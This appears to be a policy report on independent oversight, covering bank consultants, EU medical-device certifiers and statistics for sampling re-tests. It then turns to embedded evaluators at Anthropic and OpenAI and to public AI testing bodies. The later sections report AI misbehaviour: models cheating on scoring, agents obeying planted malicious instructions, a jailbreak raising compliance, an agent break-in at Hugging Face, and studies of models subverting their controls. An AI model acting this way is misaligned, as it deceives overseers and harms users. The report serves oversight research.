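- The department can speak to the consultant without the bank present.
- The consultant and the bank tell the department about material disagreements.

A list of commenters shows who tried to influence a report but not what they changed. The regulator can also require the analyst to send the first complete draft to the regulator and the firm at the same time. The firm then comments in writing, and the analyst records each change and the reason for it. Under this rule, New York's regulator would have read PwC's doubts about the data before the bank could ask PwC to delete them.

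The drawback is that analysts may write cautious first drafts and settle awkward points by phone. Requiring a short written note of every conversation about findings would make this harder, though two people determined to evade the rule still could. The firm should keep the right to correct factual errors, such as a misread record, because they waste everyone's time.

The contract should also let the regulator see the analyst's working papers (the notes, data and calculations behind the report) without the firm's permission. New York acted against PwC about six years after the work, so requiring analysts to keep their papers for only five years would not have been enough. If the firm's lawyers hire the analyst, they may claim the papers are legally privileged, so the regulator should get a waiver before the work starts.

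### Checking Europe's medical-device certifiers

A company needs a certificate from a "notified body" before it can sell most higher-risk medical devices in the European Union. Notified bodies are mostly private organisations that national authorities have designated. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* explains that nobody detected this until 2010, because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and certifiers always announced their audits in advance. An unusually high rate of ruptures prompted an investigation. By then about 400,000 women had received PIP implants, according to Pinsent Masons.

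PIP's certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, said that PIP had deceived it too. French courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or examine the devices themselves, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. So a certifier could follow the usual procedure and miss the fraud.

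The EU responded by checking the certifiers. In a joint assessment, experts from the European Commission and other member states join a certifier's national authority in examining it. Outsiders have less reason to protect a certifier that brings business to its home country. The European Commission reports 25 voluntary joint assessments in 23 countries between January 2013 and November 2014. Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013) reported that, from late 2013, a country could designate a certifier only after a joint assessment. The Commission also recommended that certifiers visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years and test samples of its products.

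*Notified bodies dropping like flies* (Maxwell, 2013) reported early results from joint audits, in which authorities had audited 12 certifiers and sanctioned at least five. If the authorities started with the certifiers that worried them most, the rest were probably better than these results suggest.

Europe had about 80 certifiers in 2013, and the number then fell. *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015), from Team-NB, an association of certifiers, gives three reasons: some could not meet the new rules, some left after an audit or joint assessment, and some merged. By 2025 about 50 held a designation under the stricter regulation that replaced the old law. Manufacturers had trouble getting certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028. Strict oversight can therefore leave too few certifiers to do the work, at least for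 some years.

Certifiers also made more surprise visits to manufacturers. In WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices* (2014), the EU's consumer commissioner claimed that consumers were safer than when the scandal broke. That is plausible, because PIP could not have counted on having time to clear away the industrial silicone before a surprise visit. But counts of audits and certifiers do not measure how many dangerous devices are still approved. To find out, someone would have to reassess a random sample of approved devices, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

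### How many reports to re-test

A regulator can work out how many back-checks it needs. If a share f of all reports is false and it re-tests n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false report is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of reports are false, a regulator that re-tests 29 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of catching at least one false report. This assumes that re-testing a false report always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the regulator needs 59 re-tests for the same chance.

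A field with a handful of firms may not produce 29 reports in a year. Suppose it produces six, and each has a 10% chance of being false. If the regulator re-tests all six, it has a 47% chance of catching a false one, because in the other 53% of years there are none to catch. After a clean year, the regulator therefore has little evidence about whether the analysts are honest or falsify one report in ten. It would have to re-test every report for almost five years to reach 29 reports. If re-tests reveal only half of false reports, the chance of catching one in a given year falls to about 26%.

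Joint assessments help here because they examine how a certifier works and do not require many reports. But they take place only every few years, and a decision about a dangerous product may be needed sooner. In a small field, the regulator should therefore repeat work within each review, where there are far more results to check.

### What to repeat inside a review

Suppose an analyst reports on 300 battery cells and has invented 30 of the results. If someone recalculates 29 randomly chosen results from the original machine logs, the chance of catching at least one invented result is slightly above 95%. If the analyst invented only three, the chance falls to about 26%. Random checks are good at catching widespread invention, but they will often miss a single false result, even when a conclusion depends on it. The regulator should deliberately select the results on which conclusions depend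 and check those.

| What to repeat | How | What it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The count of tests | Compare the report with purchase records and machine logs | Tests that the analyst or firm left out, such as two burnt cells |
| Every result that could reverse the conclusion | Have a second team redo the test | A decisive error or invention |
| Every decision to exclude data | Ask another expert to judge the reasons without seeing the first opinion | Convenient excuses for bad results |
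| The main calculations | Start again from the raw data | Wrong formulas and unsuitable assumptions |
| A random sample of everything else | Draw it after the analyst has submitted the report | Careless or invented routine work |
| The search for faults | Plant some known faults and see how many the analyst finds | A weak search that produces a clean report |

The regulator should check the count before repeating any tests, because a random sample drawn from the report cannot include tests that the report omits. If the laboratory bought 302 cells and reported on 300, the regulator should first ask about the other two.

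Planted errors are useful when the analyst's job is to find errors. In the foreclosure review, regulators could have put ten files with known errors into each team's workload. If a team found only four of them, the regulators would have had good reason to doubt the files it had passed. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and someone who knows the field has to write them.

The second team should report directly to the regulator and should not see the first team's conclusions before forming its own. In a small field the two teams may know each other or hope to work for the same firm, so the regulator's staff should do the count and the recalculations themselves, which need less specialised equipment than a new test. The regulator should set aside money for the repeats when it signs the original contract. If it waits until the report arrives, a clean result will make the extra work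 look unnecessary.

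## Judging the evaluators that AI developers invite in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also promised to let outside organisations that test models or examine safety practices work inside the company as "embedded" evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

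Reuters reported in October, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

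By the end of November the two companies had announced seven arrangements with six organisations. The table applies the four questions from the start of the report to each.

| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sets the questions and access? | Who controls the report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic, at least in the first phase | Still under negotiation in October | Anthropic can approve reports from new evaluators |
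| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic; one chapter of one risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | METR, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | Unclear | Both agree on the claims to test; OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to | Apollo; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence |
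| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI | METR's donors | METR, within one training run that both agreed on | METR; OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI | Unclear | Both; limited to OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce; OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | OpenAI | Unclear | Mostly OpenAI's needs during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

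In every case the developer chose the evaluator, and no law required it to have one. A regulator reading these evaluators' reports therefore has to consider that the developer may have passed over a stricter candidate. The other three columns vary much more.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Accenture, a large consultancy, bought the AI company Faculty this year and is working with Anthropic through it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) describes plans to simulate attacks on Anthropic's Claude models, test their safeguards, and check whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase.

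Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also sells a cybersecurity product that it launched with Anthropic. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore cost Accenture sales even if Anthropic took the criticism well.

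Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this standard depends on the measure used. According to Clubic, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. If Anthropic paid its entire $1 billion to Accenture as fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture would pass the 1% test that American energy officials used for contractors, but a regulator should also ask how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic and how much Accenture earns from selling Claude.

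Anthropic accepts that it should not pay for this work indefinitely, and thinks that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay instead. That would be only a modest improvement if Anthropic still picked the evaluator and Accenture still sold Claude. Accenture could help sooner by barring the people who evaluate Claude from any work on selling it. It could also publish what it earns from both.

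Until then, Faculty's reports are best read as Anthropic's own testing, done with outside help, and someone else would need to check a report that finds no problems.

### Anthropic and METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that this access is roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. It excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

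Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to redact information from a published report, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is currently at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator at the middle level sees more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

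Anthropic wants to see that a new evaluator can keep secrets and has the skills and resources for the work before giving it more access. That is reasonable, since a leak could help criminals as well as competitors. But the evaluator knows that Anthropic will read its report before deciding whether to expand its access, which puts pressure on it to report favorably. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its criteria for granting more access and leaving the evaluator's conclusions out of them.

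Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. David Beim's interviews at the New York Fed suggested that examiners could become deferential even with that protection. METR's staff don't have that protection, and they have to work closely with Anthropic's employees.

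### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them or their successors. They will look at whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

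OpenAI gives Apollo access only to agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI selects them.

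The restriction on contacts is a serious weakness. If a junior engineer knows that a monitoring system missed something, Apollo can speak to that engineer only if it thinks to ask and OpenAI agrees. A whistleblower would have to find another way to report the problem.

Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, which might reveal the employee's identity. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

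This rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong and a rumour in an official report could do unfair damage. It would work better if Apollo could publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, with OpenAI's reply beside it.

Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how much the redactions weaken the published case.

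The other agreements are narrower or less adversarial:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
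- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he is probably right, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is mildly reassuring about Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

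### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the agreements do not give evaluators the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that companies signed later that month, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz worries that the company is quietly retreating to the accord's weaker commitment. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

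Apollo had also asked for more access than it got. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's. It argued that problems like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with selected contacts and called it an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

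OpenAI has responded that this is a first phase and that more embedded work will follow. It told Reuters that removing confidential information is its standard practice and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. In September it had said that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and that evaluators should control their findings.

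Agreeing on the scope in advance prevents some disputes, and a four-month pilot is a sensible way to find practical problems. But nobody outside OpenAI can make it follow through with a second phase. If Apollo's access is no wider by the middle of 2027, the critics will have been right about where the arrangement was heading.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 18 September, sets out the terms that evaluators and academics thought necessary. More than 200 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it by mid-October. People from METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed in a personal capacity, so the letter is partly one side's opening position in a negotiation, but its five conditions are specific enough to compare with the agreements.

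To meet the independence condition, an evaluator must keep full editorial control, must not be owned by a developer or do other significant business with one, and must not receive payment that depends on its findings. Accenture clearly fails because it does other significant business with developers. SecureBio does not have full editorial control as long as Anthropic must approve its publications. METR comes closest to meeting the condition.

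Developers should also use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report how their conclusions differ. OpenAI does better here, using four organisations where Anthropic uses three. But each evaluator covers its own subject, so two will rarely examine the same thing, and the others may not notice if one makes a mistake. OpenAI could, for example, ask Transluce to repeat a small part of Apollo's work, without either seeing the other's results first.

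On transparency, the signatories accept redactions that protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, provided that the process has a time limit. Both developers let evaluators disclose that a report was redacted. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A developer could therefore cite intellectual property to remove the most important evidence from a report and still satisfy this condition. Apollo's attestation rule more clearly falls short of it, because the rule can be used to withhold an employee's account that contains no secrets.

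The letter also asks that evaluators be able to communicate promptly and without filtering with the developer's board. This matters when a manager has a reason to bury a result, as happened at the US aviation and nuclear regulators. An evaluator that can reach the directors has an option besides keeping quiet or starting a public dispute.

Protection from retaliation is harder to write into a contract. The signatories want safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. But a developer rarely needs to sue. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so OpenAI could drop either by letting its agreement end. A two-year term with automatic renewal would protect them better, as long as OpenAI had to give a public reason for stopping it.

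The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic nearly meets this condition, but Anthropic also withholds details of model architecture, which the exceptions don't cover. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when a question really requires them. The condition also includes candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and OpenAI falls further short of it because it selected Apollo's contacts.

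The signatories want developers to standardise and enforce conditions like these. They cite as an example AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, and its early use by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. A shared standard would help evaluators in negotiations, because a developer that wanted weaker terms would have to ask for an exception. It would also save a regulator from comparing every contract from scratch, but it could not guarantee access if developers were free to ignore it.

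### Why refusing fees does not end dependence

METR says it takes no funding from the large AI companies but acknowledges that they give it free access to their models. In November it published a review of Anthropic's research, for which it took no payment but used free tokens, the units in which developers charge for use of a model. The tokens were closer to loaned equipment than to a fee, since Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used them mostly to analyse data.

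Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR still isn't really independent of Anthropic because Anthropic has ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR came. For example, METR began at the Alignment Research Center, for which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei.

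A grant to METR's former parent four years ago is weak evidence about METR's judgement today. The stronger criticism is that METR and Anthropic share an outlook, since both worry that AI could escape human control. Kwak's work on bank regulators suggests that a shared outlook can influence people even when they have no money at stake. It might make METR's staff sympathetic to Anthropic, but it also gives them a reason to look hard for signs of danger. A regulator could address this doubt by adding an evaluator from outside the AI safety movement, such as a team of industrial safety engineers.

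METR's need for access is a more direct form of dependence. Suppose donors give an evaluator $10 million a year, and would cut that by $4 million if developers stopped giving it access. If a harsh report brings a 10% chance of losing access for three years, publishing it costs the evaluator $1.2 million on average, even though no developer has ever paid it. Losing access would also keep the staff from doing work they think is important, which may matter to them more than the money.

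Developers sometimes refuse to let outside evaluators test their models. Anthropic declined to let even the British government's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

Some measures that developers discussed with evaluators would increase this dependence. One would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave the evaluator with no alternative to its host. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and keeps its embedded team's work at Anthropic separate even from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects. Internal barriers like these seem a better way to protect trade secrets than exclusivity.

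Evaluators have provided evidence that access affects what they write. After agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

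METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two nonprofits stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

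They deserve credit for this admission, and were more open than the consultants who changed reports at the request of banks. The admission does not prove that they softened any particular finding, but it does show that the pressure can affect people who are not thinking of their own income. If METR believed that a harsh report would leave the next incident without any outside investigation, restraint might seem the responsible choice. A legal right to investigate serious incidents would change that calculation, but public funding would not, because the developer could still refuse to let anyone in.

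An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing only products already on sale. The startup Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (1 December). For its latest results, Gray Swan measured how often models cheated on a task by exploiting gaps in the scoring. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, cheated 62.8% of the time and Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, 50.9%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was only 0.8%.

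Gray Swan published those numbers without needing an invitation. It also has commercial ties, since it developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, but it reported that Nvidia's open models were among the worst for this kind of cheating. However, testing a released model comes too late to prevent its release and reveals little about how the developer trained it or used it internally.

### METR's November finding on Anthropic

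On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because, while METR was still collecting its evidence, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

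The review was separate from the embedded team's work and began earlier. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, including results from unreleased Anthropic models.

The central measurement is an index that combines scores from many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

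METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also gave little weight to informal polls in which employees using Anthropic's best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive, which an evaluator trying to produce a dramatic result would have emphasized.

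METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

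Even a trivial difference in measurement, such as 1.97 instead of 2, matters if a company's safety policy attaches consequences to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

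In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and framing of a staff survey. Anthropic could then have looked for a friendlier evaluator, but it gave METR wider access instead. This is the best evidence so far that a developer will tolerate an unfavourable report.

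This evidence is still limited, because fast progress is not obviously bad news for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and the finding supports Amodei's argument that AI is increasingly building its successors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A harder test would be a finding, a week before a model's launch, that it was too dangerous to release.

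### What Anthropic removed

For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has over the embedded team's reports. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

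In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that it had seen no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also said that its understanding of bottlenecks had changed several times during the review and that it lacked confidence in this conclusion. Because of the redaction, readers cannot check the analysis behind this tentative judgement.

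Outsiders can check a little of the rest by comparing METR's estimate of the speedup with Anthropic's. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7. METR's figure was close to that, and METR explained that it was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The safety argument is plausible, though it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence it applies to.

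Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why the loss matters more for AI than for some other kinds of review. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views, some weeks before the November report. She argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can sign a short opinion because accounting rules make its meaning roughly clear to readers. An AI evaluator's opinion means much less without the evidence, because another competent evaluator might interpret the same evidence differently. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence in its own review had several plausible interpretations.

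A regulator can check METR's judgement without publishing a developer's secrets. It can require the evaluator to send it the complete report before the developer redacts anything, and have its own staff check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusions. It can also decide disputed redactions itself, so that the developer has to explain to the regulator why publishing each passage would cause harm. Since most technical secrets lose their value within a few years, each redaction should expire on a set date unless the developer can justify keeping it.

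## Giving public bodies their own capacity to test frontier AI

To check an evaluator's redacted evidence, a government must employ people who understand it. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body with such people. The British and American bodies test models when developers agree. The European body is a regulator that can demand access, but only since August 2026.

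### Staff, money and powers

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for it in October.

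The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it.

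The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It employs around 125 people, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express), but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
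| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team with recent departures | About 125, including 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Money | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff in 2025 job advertisements | Federal scales, which mostly stop just below $200,000 | EU scales, with many specialists on temporary contracts |
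| Computing | Priority access to public supercomputers | Enough to run large downloaded models | Secure test environments under construction |
| Power to compel access | None | None | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Usual source of access | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Requests backed by fines |

The unit's 36 staff could do a fair amount of testing. METR's November review of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or roughly six and a half months of one person's work. The EU's code of practice for developers names four risks to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. One review of that size for each risk would take 26 months of one person's work per model. The unit could therefore cover about 16 models a year if its staff took no holidays and did nothing else, but they also have to read developers'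 documents and follow up incidents.

### Testing models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. A public body does not need permission to test such an open-weight model.

The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that finds a dangerous ability in a new closed model can therefore plan on criminals having a similar tool, without the developer's safeguards, within a year.

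Such tests can still underestimate a model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Suppose a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts. A tester who can afford ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who can afford 200 has a 98% chance. When tests find no dangerous capability, a regulator should therefore ask how much computing power the testers used.

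The American centre published a study of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Its staff downloaded the models, ran them on the centre's own servers, and compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests. When the staff used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted for them to find.

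DeepSeek could not have prevented these tests or asked for changes to the report. But politics influenced what the centre studied. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as a reason to prefer American AI. The numbers may still be right, and other laboratories can check them by downloading and testing the same models. It is unclear, however, whether the department would have published an equally unflattering report on an American company.

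### Testing models that the developer still controls

Tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, show how much a developer's cooperation helps public testers. OpenAI gave the American centre early access in July 2025. According to OpenAI, the centre's staff found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of feeding the agent false instructions. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

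The British institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given the institute's staff versions of its models with some protections removed, and let them read the reasoning of its misuse monitor. An ordinary customer would have seen only the models' answers and refusals, and would have struggled to work out which protection had failed.

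These good results came from voluntary cooperation. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to voluntary tests before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had, and that the centre had by then completed more than 40 assessments. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a British minister likewise described the institute's tests as "voluntary collaboration" and said the institute had tested more than 30 models.

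But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. The British institute had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to a minister in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic later declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Another government can also block access. A member of the House of Lords said in the same debate that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen.

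Public money does not remove this dependence, though the institute's staff have a somewhat stronger position than METR's because their government can threaten to legislate. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that the British government was asked in 2025 about binding regulatory functions for the institute and replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That answer makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, but no existing British regulator tests frontier models before release.

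### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission a sequence of powers over developers of general-purpose models:

1. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over documents and other information.
2. If that information isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.
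3. For the evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through a software connection or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline.
4. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation on its behalf.
5. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. This gives a developer that would like to hide something a reason to grant access, because refusing an evaluator's request would otherwise bring it only some bad publicity.

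According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office took the first step in late August by sending out requests for information, some of which covered security, monitoring and independent evaluations of models. The office could learn a lot from the answers before it tests anything, such as which evaluators a developer hired and what those evaluators could see.

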